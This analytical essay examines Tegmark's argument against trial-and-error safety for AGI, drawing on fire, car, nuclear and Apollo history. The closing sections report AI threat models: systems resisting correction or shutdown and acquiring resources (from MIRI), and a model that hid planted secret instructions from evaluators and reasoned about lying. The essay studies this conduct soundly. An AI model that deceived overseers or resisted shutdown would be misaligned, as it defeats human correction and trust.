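# Tegmark's fire-extinguisher analogy: learning from mistakes or getting AGI right the first time

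## What Tegmark argues

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has used the fire-extinguisher analogy in various forms since 2015. He says people learned to live with fire and cars by having accidents and then inventing fire extinguishers and seat belts, a method he calls learning from mistakes. He thinks this is the wrong method for nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a single accident with either may do too much harm.

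Tegmark worked on cosmology before he moved his research group to AI. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technology, and he now chairs it. In his 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches human intelligence at all tasks. Superintelligence, in the same talk, is AI vastly smarter than people in all ways. He thinks AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly: once AI can do everything people can, AI systems will also do most of the work of improving AI, possibly much faster than human researchers would. (Tegmark himself calls this possibility controversial.)

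The analogy is part of Tegmark's larger idea of a wisdom race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. He explained the idea in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016), an essay he wrote for Edge.org in December 2015. With fire and cars, wisdom could fall behind for a while because it would catch up when people needed it. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future AI, Tegmark wanted people to develop the wisdom in advance. He credits Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, with an explanation of why they so often don't. Incentives can trap everyone in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone although all would do better by cooperating. If he is right, people may see an accident coming and still have no good reason to be the ones who prevent it.

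### The passage in *Life 3.0*

Tegmark gives the argument most carefully in chapter 3 of his book *Life 3.0* (2017), under the heading "Bugs vs. Robust AI". He writes that people invented fire, repeatedly got it wrong, and then invented the fire extinguisher, the fire exit, the fire alarm and the fire department. They invented the automobile, repeatedly crashed, and then came up with seat belts, air bags and self-driving cars. Learning from mistakes was good enough, he argues, because the accidents were few and limited enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm. But as technology becomes more powerful, it will eventually reach a level at which "even a single accident could be devastating enough to outweigh all benefits".

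Tegmark says others have argued that an accidental global nuclear war or a bioengineered pandemic could be such an accident. He leaves the question of whether AI could cause human extinction to the next chapter. Even without such extreme examples, he argues, growing technological power means that "we should rely less on the trial-and-error approach to safety engineering". He points out that society already does this, since it spends more on the safety of nuclear reactors than on the safety of mousetraps. He wants more proactive safety engineering, which means working out what could go wrong and preventing it before the first accident. For AI, he divides this work into verification, validation, security and control.

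Tegmark does not rule out mistakes in this passage, and he spends the next several pages drawing lessons from old ones, including an exploded Ariane 5 rocket and a ferry that left harbour with its bow doors open. His test compares a technology's benefits with the harm done by accidents. In notation that is not his, let *B* be the total benefit of a technology, *h* the harm of a typical accident, and *n* the number of accidents people go through before they have learned enough. Trial and error is worthwhile as long as *n* × *h* is smaller than *B*, so the benefits outweigh the harm for up to about *B*/*h* accidents. That number is huge for cars. By Tegmark's figures, road accidents killed over 1.2 million people in 2015, yet hardly anyone proposes to give up cars. The number falls below one when a technology's first accident would outweigh all its benefits.

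Put like this, the argument has a gap, because more power raises *B* as well as *h*. Tegmark said in a 2018 interview with VentureBeat that the more powerful a technology is, the more good and the more bad people can do with it. The tolerable number of accidents shrinks only if the harm grows faster than the benefit, and he does not argue for that in the passage. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson was not convinced of any general trend towards needing more proactive effort. He thought nuclear power a particularly bad example, since excessive proactive regulation had arguably killed it. Hanson also complained that Tegmark treats future AI as a huge outlier, a technology that could kill everyone the first time anything goes wrong, without arguing for this in enough detail. That complaint is weaker against the chapter 3 passage than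 against what Tegmark was saying elsewhere.

### A graded claim and an absolute one

Tegmark made the point more briefly and forcefully in talks and interviews. The radio network PRI published one of these interviews in September 2017. A month later he wrote *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* for the broadcaster NPR, and then he gave the TED talk. His earliest version, a short answer for Edge.org called *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), was the mildest.

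| Source | Technologies or accidents he names | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Let's Get Prepared!*, 2015 | Nuclear energy, synthetic biology, AI | Managing the impact becomes "progressively more important" |
| Wisdom race essay, December 2015 | Nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, strong AI | Learning from mistakes is "not a desirable strategy" |
| *Life 3.0*, 2017 | Accidental nuclear war, engineered pandemic, possibly future AI | "Rely less" on trial and error |
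| PRI, September 2017 | Nuclear weapons, superhuman AI | "A terrible strategy" |
| NPR article, October 2017 | Nuclear weapons, superintelligent AI | "An awful strategy"; "even a single mistake is unacceptable" |
| TED talk, 2018 | Nuclear weapons, AGI | "A lousy strategy" |

Two different claims are mixed together here. The graded claim, which is the one in the book, goes like this:

1. People have kept technology beneficial mainly by trial and error.
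2. This worked because accidents were few and limited enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm.
3. As technology grows more powerful, its worst accidents grow too, until a single one could outweigh all the benefits.
4. Therefore, the more powerful a technology is, the less people should rely on trial and error and the more they should invest in preventing accidents beforehand.

The absolute claim comes from the talks and articles:

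1. To learn from a mistake, people need another chance afterwards.
2. With nuclear weapons and superhuman AI, there may be no other chance.
3. Therefore no mistake with these technologies is acceptable, and people have to get things right the first time.

A reader can accept the graded claim and reject the absolute one. Ordinary cases, such as people taking more care over reactors than mousetraps, are some evidence for the graded claim but not for the absolute one, which depends on AI being able to cause an accident after which nobody can apply the lesson. Tegmark usually hedges the absolute claim. He told the TED audience that the first try "might be" the only one and said "probably" to PRI, and he drops the hedge only in the NPR article.

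The word "mistake" is also too broad. In the book, Tegmark writes about very severe accidents, but a mistake could be anything from a global war to a software bug that a tester finds. A rule against all mistakes would rule out most testing. He is unlikely to mean that, since his model for getting things right the first time is the Apollo programme, whose engineers looked for everything that could go wrong.

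Tegmark makes a similar slip over nuclear weapons. His example in *Life 3.0* is an event, accidental global nuclear war, but in his talks it is the technology. The book's version is better, because people have made mistakes with nuclear weapons, survived them, and had the chance to learn from them. Tegmark himself counts over a dozen occasions, in his wisdom race essay, on which the world came close to accidental nuclear war. The war itself is the accident that must not happen even once. He got this right with VentureBeat, where he imagined someone looking at thousands of mushroom clouds and proposing to learn from the mistake.

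### Häfele and Bostrom

Wolf Häfele, a reactor designer, wrote about the limits of trial and error well before Tegmark, in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), a paper on the public opposition to nuclear energy. Häfele distinguishes two sources of risk in a machine. Engineers may not fully know the laws of nature involved, which research can in principle fix. They may also not fully know the particular circumstances, such as the exact state of a component at a given moment, and measurement can never make that knowledge complete. Engineers have traditionally dealt with circumstances by trial and error, building a machine, watching how it behaves and then building a better one.

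Häfele writes that "it is not acceptable to learn reactor safety by trial and error" because the consequences would reach too far. He adds that every country is too small for such an experiment, and eventually the globe is too.

So reactor engineers test the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately, and then reason about how the parts will behave together. But combining the parts creates circumstances that the separate tests did not cover. Engineers can test larger units, but even a test of the whole plant shows only that one device worked at one time and place, which doesn't support a general conclusion. Häfele concludes that engineers can push the risk below any small number they choose but never down to zero. Arguments about the remaining risk cannot end in proof because nobody can run the experiment, a condition he calls "hypotheticality."

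He sees the same problem in nuclear war. Armies had always developed new weapons by trial and error, but they could not do this with nuclear weapons because an interdependent civilisation has no isolated places left to practise in. As a partial substitute for learning from accidents, he points to the licensing of nuclear plants in the United States, where designers have to answer their opponents' arguments in a formal procedure with deadlines and several rounds.

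Häfele thought many critics of nuclear power were wrong, and he wanted people to weigh its residual risk against its benefits and the risks of the alternatives. If the risk never reaches zero, "get things right the first time" has to allow some acceptable probability of failure rather than demand certainty, and Tegmark's slogan does not specify how small that probability should be.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to a narrower class of disasters. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose makers mistakenly give it the wrong goals. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", he writes of such risks. He argues that waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from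 experience is unworkable, so people need foresight and a willingness to accept the moral and economic costs of prevention.

Häfele and Bostrom make similar-sounding arguments, but they disagree about which hazards are beyond trial and error. Bostrom lists Chernobyl, together with car accidents and both world wars, among the hazards that people have managed by trial and error. He considers even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan survivable. Häfele had already ruled out trial and error for reactors thirteen years before Chernobyl. I think they differ because Häfele holds that learning from a reactor disaster is unacceptable, while Bostrom holds that learning from extinction is impossible. Tegmark's description of learning from mistakes as a "lousy strategy" covers both objections.

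Limiting the cost-benefit argument to Bostrom's class of existential disasters also closes its gap. Such a disaster destroys a technology's future benefits along with everything else, so a larger *B* no longer offsets the loss. But the argument then covers only existential accidents, and anyone who applies it to AI has to show that AI could cause one.

### From safety research to prohibition

In 2017 Tegmark's main remedy was research. The first of four steps in his NPR article was to make AI safety research a national priority, funded by the National Science Foundation and other agencies. The others were a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, a fair distribution of the wealth AI creates, and more thought about what sort of future people want. He did not want to hold AI back. "I don't think we should try to stop technology. I think it's impossible", he told PRI. In the TED talk he reported,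 with some surprise, that most people in an opinion poll wanted humanity to build superintelligence.

On 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), FLI published a statement against building it. The text is one sentence long, and Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's press release, gives it in full. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which nobody should lift before two conditions hold:

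1. On safety, there must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. On public opinion, there must be "strong public buy-in".

The release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the one in the TED talk. Signatories interpreted the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that people had asked for in 2023. The wording allows either emphasis because the prohibition has no end date but could be lifted under certain conditions.

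Only the safety condition follows from the fire-extinguisher analogy. The condition of public buy-in is a democratic demand, and without that buy-in the prohibition would stay in place even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe. In a US poll that FLI published with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's summary was that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to come from the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, which is a different question.

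Tegmark's position has changed since 2017, but less than it appears. He already wanted to ban autonomous weapons then, and he often pointed to the ban on biological weapons as a success. The 2025 campaign would also still allow AI tools that solve particular problems in health, energy or education. In 2017 he wanted safety research to keep up with AI as it advanced, whereas under the statement, development of superintelligence waits until the research has succeeded. Because a prohibition would bind all the competitors at once, it also addresses the incentive problem from his wisdom race essay, which research alone does not.

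Lawmakers have since taken up the idea. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. Tegmark has also called for outside experts with no conflict of interest to evaluate risky systems before release. In a live episode of the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, recorded at an MIT symposium in 2026 and available on the Masters of Scale website, he complained that a sandwich shop has to pass an inspection before it sells a sandwich, while an AI company may release what it likes. By September he was calling for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). Such an agency would examine systems that companies have already built, whereas the 2025 statement would stop superintelligence from being developed.

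## How fire, cars, nuclear weapons and Apollo were made safer

Tegmark's history of fire and cars is brief: people had accidents and then invented safety devices. Several things have to happen between the accident and the safer world:

1. Something fails and does harm.
2. Enough people and evidence survive for an investigation.
3. Investigators find the cause.
4. Someone designs a fix.
5. The fix spreads to the people who need it.

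An unrecoverable failure, meaning an accident after which nobody can apply the lesson, breaks this chain at the survival step. The chain never broke for fire and cars, but it was slow, and much of the delay came after someone had designed a fix.

### Fire

People used fire for hundreds of thousands of years before Ambrose Godfrey, a London chemist, patented the first fire extinguisher in 1723. It was a cask of fire-quenching liquid with gunpowder inside, and the explosion scattered the liquid over the flames. In the 1810s George Manby, an English militia captain, invented an extinguisher closer to the modern kind, reportedly after watching firemen in Edinburgh fail to reach the upper floors of a burning building. His was a copper vessel of potassium carbonate solution under compressed air that one person could carry upstairs. Boston opened the first telegraph fire alarm system in 1852, with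 street boxes that signalled the location of a fire to a central office.

Building rules usually followed disasters. Within six months of the Great Fire of London in 1666, Parliament required new houses in the city to be of brick or stone. In March 1911, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers, some of them behind a locked door. The state passed dozens of factory laws over the next few years. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes model codes, set up a committee in 1913 and published its national code for building exits in 1927, sixteen years after the fire. The code applied only where a city or state adopted it.

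Fire extinguishers are a small part of fire safety. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) puts US spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, including materials, code compliance and detection. He points out that people make everything around the match safe rather than trying to make the match itself safe. He also lists fire among the hazards that markets handle badly, because some of the harm falls on third parties.

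A fire code also combines the two methods Tegmark contrasts, learning from mistakes and getting things right the first time. The rule about unlocked exits came from trial and error, but an inspector who applies it to a new theatre is preventing deaths before that theatre has had a fire.

### Cars

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) shows that US road deaths fell from 24.08 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to 5.50 in 1966 and 1.19 in 2024. For 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated 36,640 deaths and a rate of 1.10 in a press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. At the 1921 rate, the driving that Americans did in 2024 would have killed about 790,000 people instead of 39,254.

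Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats before he joined Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt. Volvo began fitting it in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent. From January 1968, a federal standard required lap belts in new US cars, and shoulder belts for the outer front seats in most of them. But no US state required people to wear seat belts until New York did in December 1984. The Australian state of Victoria had done so in 1970.

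| Step | Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles that year | US road deaths since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo introduces the three-point belt | 1959 | 5.17 | 1.21 million (1900–1958) |
| Federal standard requires belts in new cars | 1968 | 5.29 | 385,000 (1959–1967) |
| New York requires people to wear them | 1984 | 2.58 | 845,000 (1968–1984) |
| Latest full year | 2025 | 1.10 | 1.65 million (1985–2025) |

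More Americans died on the roads between the introduction of Volvo's seat belt in 1959 and New York's seat-belt law than in all the years of motoring before Volvo's belt. Belts could not have saved most of them, since many were pedestrians or motorcyclists, and a belt only roughly halves a front-seat occupant's risk of death. But if everyone had worn one from 1959 and that had prevented only one in five of these deaths, nearly a quarter of a million more people would have survived.

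Seat belts explain only part of the fall in the death rate. The rate had already dropped almost fivefold between 1921 and 1959, and it has dropped almost fivefold again since. Better roads, brakes, traffic signals and emergency medicine also helped, but the death rates alone don't show how much each contributed. The rate has also risen at times, including from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, the year Congress gave the federal government authority over vehicle safety, and from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021.

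In *Life 3.0* Tegmark says that learning from mistakes was good enough because accidents were few and limited. Car accidents have not been few, and about four million Americans have died in them since 1900. Trial and error was still possible because each crash was small enough that investigators, manufacturers and legislators survived to learn from it.

### A calculation about the atmosphere

Physicists working on the first atomic bomb had to consider an accident that nobody would survive to investigate. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

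Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how physicists dealt with the risk of ignition. J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, after whom Tegmark later named the "Compton constant", a probability of losing control of advanced AI. They concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe estimated that the bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed for ignition. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, however, so when the first bomb went off in July 1945, physicists thought ignition was very unlikely but could not rule it out.

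Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a full calculation the following year. Suppose that air has reached a temperature *T*. Let *P*(*T*) be the rate at which fusion produces energy and *L*(*T*) the rate at which the hot electrons radiate it away. The three defined a safety factor:

*S*(*T*) = *L*(*T*) / *P*(*T*)

The reaction can sustain itself only if *S* falls below one. Where the physicists who did the 1946 calculation lacked data, they chose pessimistic assumptions. In one version they even ignored the electrical repulsion that makes fusion rare at low energies. *S* still stayed above one, although the margin shrank at higher temperatures. They nevertheless asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reactions with a purpose-built accelerator,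 without being told directly why anyone wanted the numbers. They found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 group had assumed.

This is good evidence that people can investigate a possible catastrophe before it happens. It is weaker evidence that they can prevent one, because the danger turned out not to exist, so nobody had to design a safeguard. The order of events is also a little uncomfortable, since the estimate came first, then the bomb, then the full calculation and finally the measurements.

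### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen explains that they thought only one isotope in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. But the other, lithium-7, turned into tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, much faster than they expected. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, lithium-6 made up only 40% of the lithium, so the designers had misjudged the larger part. Nielsen compares this with the nitrogen calculation and is glad that the lithium calculation was the one that was wrong.

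Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a US government history, dispute the usual account that the unexpected yield caused the disaster that followed. Eleven days before the explosion, the designers told the test's scientific leaders that the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. The task force's policy was to protect people against the maximum possible yield, and equipment only against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, used an even higher figure to set the distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives.

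The fallout was a separate failure. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that it would have reached inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, because the height and shape of the cloud do not depend strongly on yield. A 7-megaton shot later in the series made a cloud of similar size. The scientists had also put Bravo on a reef, where they could attach their instruments, and the explosion threw up coral debris that fell back quickly. About 665 islanders received too much radiation. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) adds the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, to those exposed, and puts the number of people evacuated at over 230. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the device, so he was not a neutral judge of its planners, but the message about the maximum yield dates from before the test.

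Planning therefore worked against the danger the planners had quantified but failed against the one they had misjudged. The lesson took years to spread. Bravo provoked protests around the world, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not agree to stop testing in the atmosphere until 1963. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980.

### Accidents with the bombs themselves

*One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts the history of US nuclear weapon safety. Its author, Jason Weaver, is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the complete weapon. The first recorded accident was in 1950, when the crew of a failing B-36 bomber dropped its weapon into the Pacific and bailed out. More than 30 accidents and incidents followed between 1951 and 1960. Such accidents could not cause a nuclear explosion as long as crews kept the nuclear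 core separate until shortly before use. But in the late 1950s designers began to seal the core inside the weapon, so safety then depended on switches.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two such bombs on board. One came down by parachute with little damage. The break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. According to a later memo by Parker Jones, another Sandia engineer, the fourth was a single low-voltage switch, of a type that shorted wires or human error had sometimes left in the wrong position during flights.

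In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered radioactive material. Two years later a B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its weapons. The day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

That March, Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set numerical limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, calls them a reaction to the accidents. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, still lists them as requirements for every US weapon:

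- **Normal conditions:** at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- **Accidents:** at most one in a million for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions.
- **One-point safety:** if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

Real accidents could not realistically show that a weapon met these limits. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none with a nuclear detonation. If every accident carried the same independent probability *p* of a detonation, the chance of no detonations in 32 accidents would be (1 − *p*)³². That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 9%, so the accident record, taken alone, is compatible with a risk roughly 90,000 times the permitted one in a million. Showing in this way that a weapon met the limit would take about three million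 accidents without a detonation.

Sandia's safety engineers saw the problem and began to study how components fail. They heated and damaged parts, and the results shocked even them. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers assembled the evidence in a "burned board room" for managers and visiting officials, and within two years they had a new design approach.

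The new approach surrounds the critical components with a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. Energy can pass through the barrier only by way of a strong link, a switch that stays safe under severe stress and responds only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. The barrier also encloses a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early in a fire, so the weapon should be unable to detonate by the time the barrier fails. Designers also use two independent safety systems. Engineers can test for a failure rate of one in a thousand, and two independent systems that each fail at that rate fail together once in a million times. This calculation holds only if the systems are independent, and several of the Goldsboro mechanisms evidently were not.

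This foresight came out of accidents. In 1964, for example, a bomber in Indiana slid on ice and caught fire, exposing its bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat. Wolfgang explains that the designers had not anticipated that combination, and that it persuaded them to stop designing for a list of expected conditions. The fixes also spread slowly. Weaver describes waits of years and even decades for military approval and money, partly because every extra safety device might stop the weapon from working in a war. The delay was easier to defend because there had been no detonation.

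### The war that has not happened

An accidental nuclear detonation would be terrible, but most of the world would survive to investigate it, whereas an accidental nuclear war might leave few people able to do so. Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* that neither has ever happened, nor has an unauthorised or mistaken launch. Engineers can burn a circuit board to see what it does, but they can't stage a nuclear war to test the safeguards, so people have only near misses to learn from.

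Nielsen credits two men with each stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. Vasili Arkhipov was aboard a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 and is said to have opposed firing its nuclear torpedo. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Nielsen is probably too definite, because accounts of the submarine incident rest largely on later recollections, and Petrov's superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him.

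People have learned from nuclear near misses. The year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link. But people learn less from a near miss than from an accident, because a near miss shows which safeguards failed but not how likely the last one was to hold. After Petrov's false alarm, engineers could study the satellites, but they could not find out what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

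The long peace between nuclear powers is some evidence that the safeguards are good, but less than one might expect. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who studies nuclear risk, compares two possible failure rates for deterrence. At one in 100 million per year, the risk would be comparable to that of an extinction-level asteroid and, he thinks, acceptable. At 1% per year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in their lifetime.

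The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. At Hellman's lower rate, 77 years without a nuclear war between the powers would be almost certain. At 1% per year, the chance would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put about 68% on the lower rate and 32% on the higher one. That is a modest shift for 77 years of experience, and the calculation assumes that the risk stayed constant, which it surely did not. The record is also biased, because the worst outcomes would have left fewer people alive to make the calculation. To separate safety from luck, analysts have to look at how the warning systems work and how often they fail, much as Sandia's engineers had to look inside the bomb.

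### Apollo

Tegmark's model for getting things right the first time is the Apollo programme. NASA planned it with great care, but a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee on 27 January 1967, before any Apollo crew had flown. They were sealed in the Apollo 1 capsule for a launch rehearsal. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and a lot of flammable material. The inner hatch opened inwards, and once the fire had raised the pressure nobody could pull it open. NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

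Investigators never established exactly what ignited the fire, though they suspected the wiring. Engineers could still fix most of what had made it deadly. They designed a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, protected the wiring and filled the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. The first crewed Apollo flight was in October 1968, about 21 months after the fire, and the first Moon landing was in July 1969.

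Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, had died in a similar way in 1961, when he was fatally burned in an oxygen-rich chamber. The Soviet Union kept his death secret until the 1980s. It is hard to say whether the news would have changed NASA's plans, since American test chambers had had oxygen fires too. Even with those fires on record, the planners didn't see that a rehearsal with an unfuelled rocket was dangerous.

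After the fire, NASA worked up to the landing step by step. Apollo 7 tested the capsule in Earth orbit, Apollo 8 flew round the Moon, Apollo 9 tried out the lander near Earth, and Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the touchdown. The Saturn V rocket was an exception. To save time, NASA tested all its stages together on its first flight, which went well. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently and two engines shut down early. Engineers worked out the causes through tests and analysis on the ground, and the third Saturn V carried the crew of Apollo 8.

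Engineers made Apollo and nuclear weapons safer both by planning ahead and by learning from mistakes, the two approaches Tegmark contrasts. Planning helped them identify what they had to get right and how much margin to leave. Smaller failures exposed what the planners had missed, such as the hatch at NASA and the melting circuit boards at Sandia. Those failures were useful because they involved the same parts as the disaster the engineers feared, but left enough people alive and enough time to change the design. The Goldsboro bomb accident met both conditions. A false missile warning meets them only in part, since it tests the satellites and the officer on duty but not the leaders who would have to decide how to respond.

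## When one accident costs too much, and how to prepare for it

Tegmark's threshold is the point at which a single accident would outweigh all the benefits of a technology. Suppose a technology brings 1,000 units of benefit. Forty accidents that each do 1 unit of harm leave 960, so people can learn from them and still benefit overall. If the technology could instead have one accident that does 5,000 units of harm, it has passed the threshold, but it may still be worth having because the accident may never happen. If the accident has probability *p*, the expected result is 1,000 − 5,000*p*, which reaches zero at 1,000/5,000, or 20%. This is the ratio *B*/*h* from earlier, which gives the number of accidents the benefits can offset when it is above one, and the highest probability of a single accident that people should accept when it is below one.

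| Case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Forty accidents costing 1 each | 960 |
| 10% chance of an accident costing 5,000 | 500 |
| 20% chance | 0 |
| 30% chance | −500 |
| 30% chance, cut to 10% by spending 100 on prevention | 400 |
| 30% chance, cut to 29% by spending 100 on prevention | −550 |

So people deciding whether to build the technology need to know how severe the accident would be, how likely it is, and how much preparation can lower that probability. If preparation achieves little, the sensible choices are to wait or to do without the technology.

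The acceptable probability of an accident can be very low. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. It is worth taking only if the passengers value their lives at less than 500 minutes of delay, a little over eight hours.

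Small risks also add up. If each of 50 independent steps has a 1% chance of unrecoverable failure, the chance of getting through them all is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require cutting the risk at each step to about 0.1%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, describes the same effect as a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to 50%. At 1% per step, that is about 69 steps. In practice the risk would change along the way, since people might get better at controlling AI systems while the systems became harder to control.

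### Why AGI might defeat trial and error

The worst possibility with AGI is an unrecoverable failure, after which nobody can apply the lesson. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about a "first critical try", the first time an AI system is able to cause an unrecoverable failure if its safety measures do not work. He left open the possibility that scientists could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but worried that they would have neither.

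The claim that AGI could cause such a failure rests on argument. MIRI's 2025 position statement, *The Problem*, starts from the fact that an AI system needs to get round obstacles to complete long and difficult tasks. If it has the wrong goal, people who want to correct it or switch it off are obstacles too. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to acquire them, and if it is far more capable than people it will probably succeed. Tegmark gave Democracy Now! a shorter version in July 2026, pointing out that humans are not the ones in the cages at the zoo. There is no direct evidence for either version, because no AI system has caused an unrecoverable failure, and such evidence would come too late to be useful.

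Trial and error also fails when people don't see the error. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so the developers let the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks that a standard way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the same flaw. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of what they rate highly. This fixes only the problems that raters notice, even in a model that isn't clever enough to deceive anyone.

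A more capable system might hide its problems deliberately. MIRI compares testing such a system to giving a candidate for high office some power in a board game while the candidate knows that you are watching. Work that Anthropic published in January 2024 provides some experimental evidence for this concern. Researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions, and it kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie to its evaluators. The experiment shows that good behaviour under test can be misleading. Because the researchers planted the secret themselves, it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a model like this.

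Sometimes people miss a danger because they fail to ask the right question, even though nobody is hiding anything. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and shares the plans without thinking to ask whether the design could also be used to make a bomb. The planners of Castle Bravo made a similar mistake about the fallout. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have needed to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the harm. This is good evidence that trial and error can miss a problem that develops slowly, though people did eventually discover the harm and change the fuel.

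The opposite worry is that AI will improve too quickly for anyone to correct it. MIRI cites Go, where AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. One system, AlphaGo Zero, went from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any human in three days. That is real evidence of speed, but a program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and it can't run a factory or a laboratory that way. MIRI partly accepts this objection, comparing a fast-thinking AI system to a car that is a hundred times faster but doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. It still expects such a system to find ways to need fewer tests.

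The last difficulty is that lessons from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones. Developers can practise on today's models as often as they like, but MIRI argues that many important problems will not appear until a system is powerful enough to be dangerous. Testing a system that has no chance of taking control reveals little about what it would do if it had one. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, admitted part of this in 2023, when it wrote that its methods relied on human supervision and would not scale to AI much smarter than people. This concern also rests mostly on argument, since nobody has a superintelligence to test the old lessons on. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky here and expects researchers to learn a great deal from earlier, safer failures.

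Wentworth's essay mainly advises researchers on what to study. He reasons that if trial and error works for AI, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails. That is a good reason to study those cases, but not evidence that they are likely. He also treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it could easily work for some problems and not for others.

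### Verification, validation, security and control

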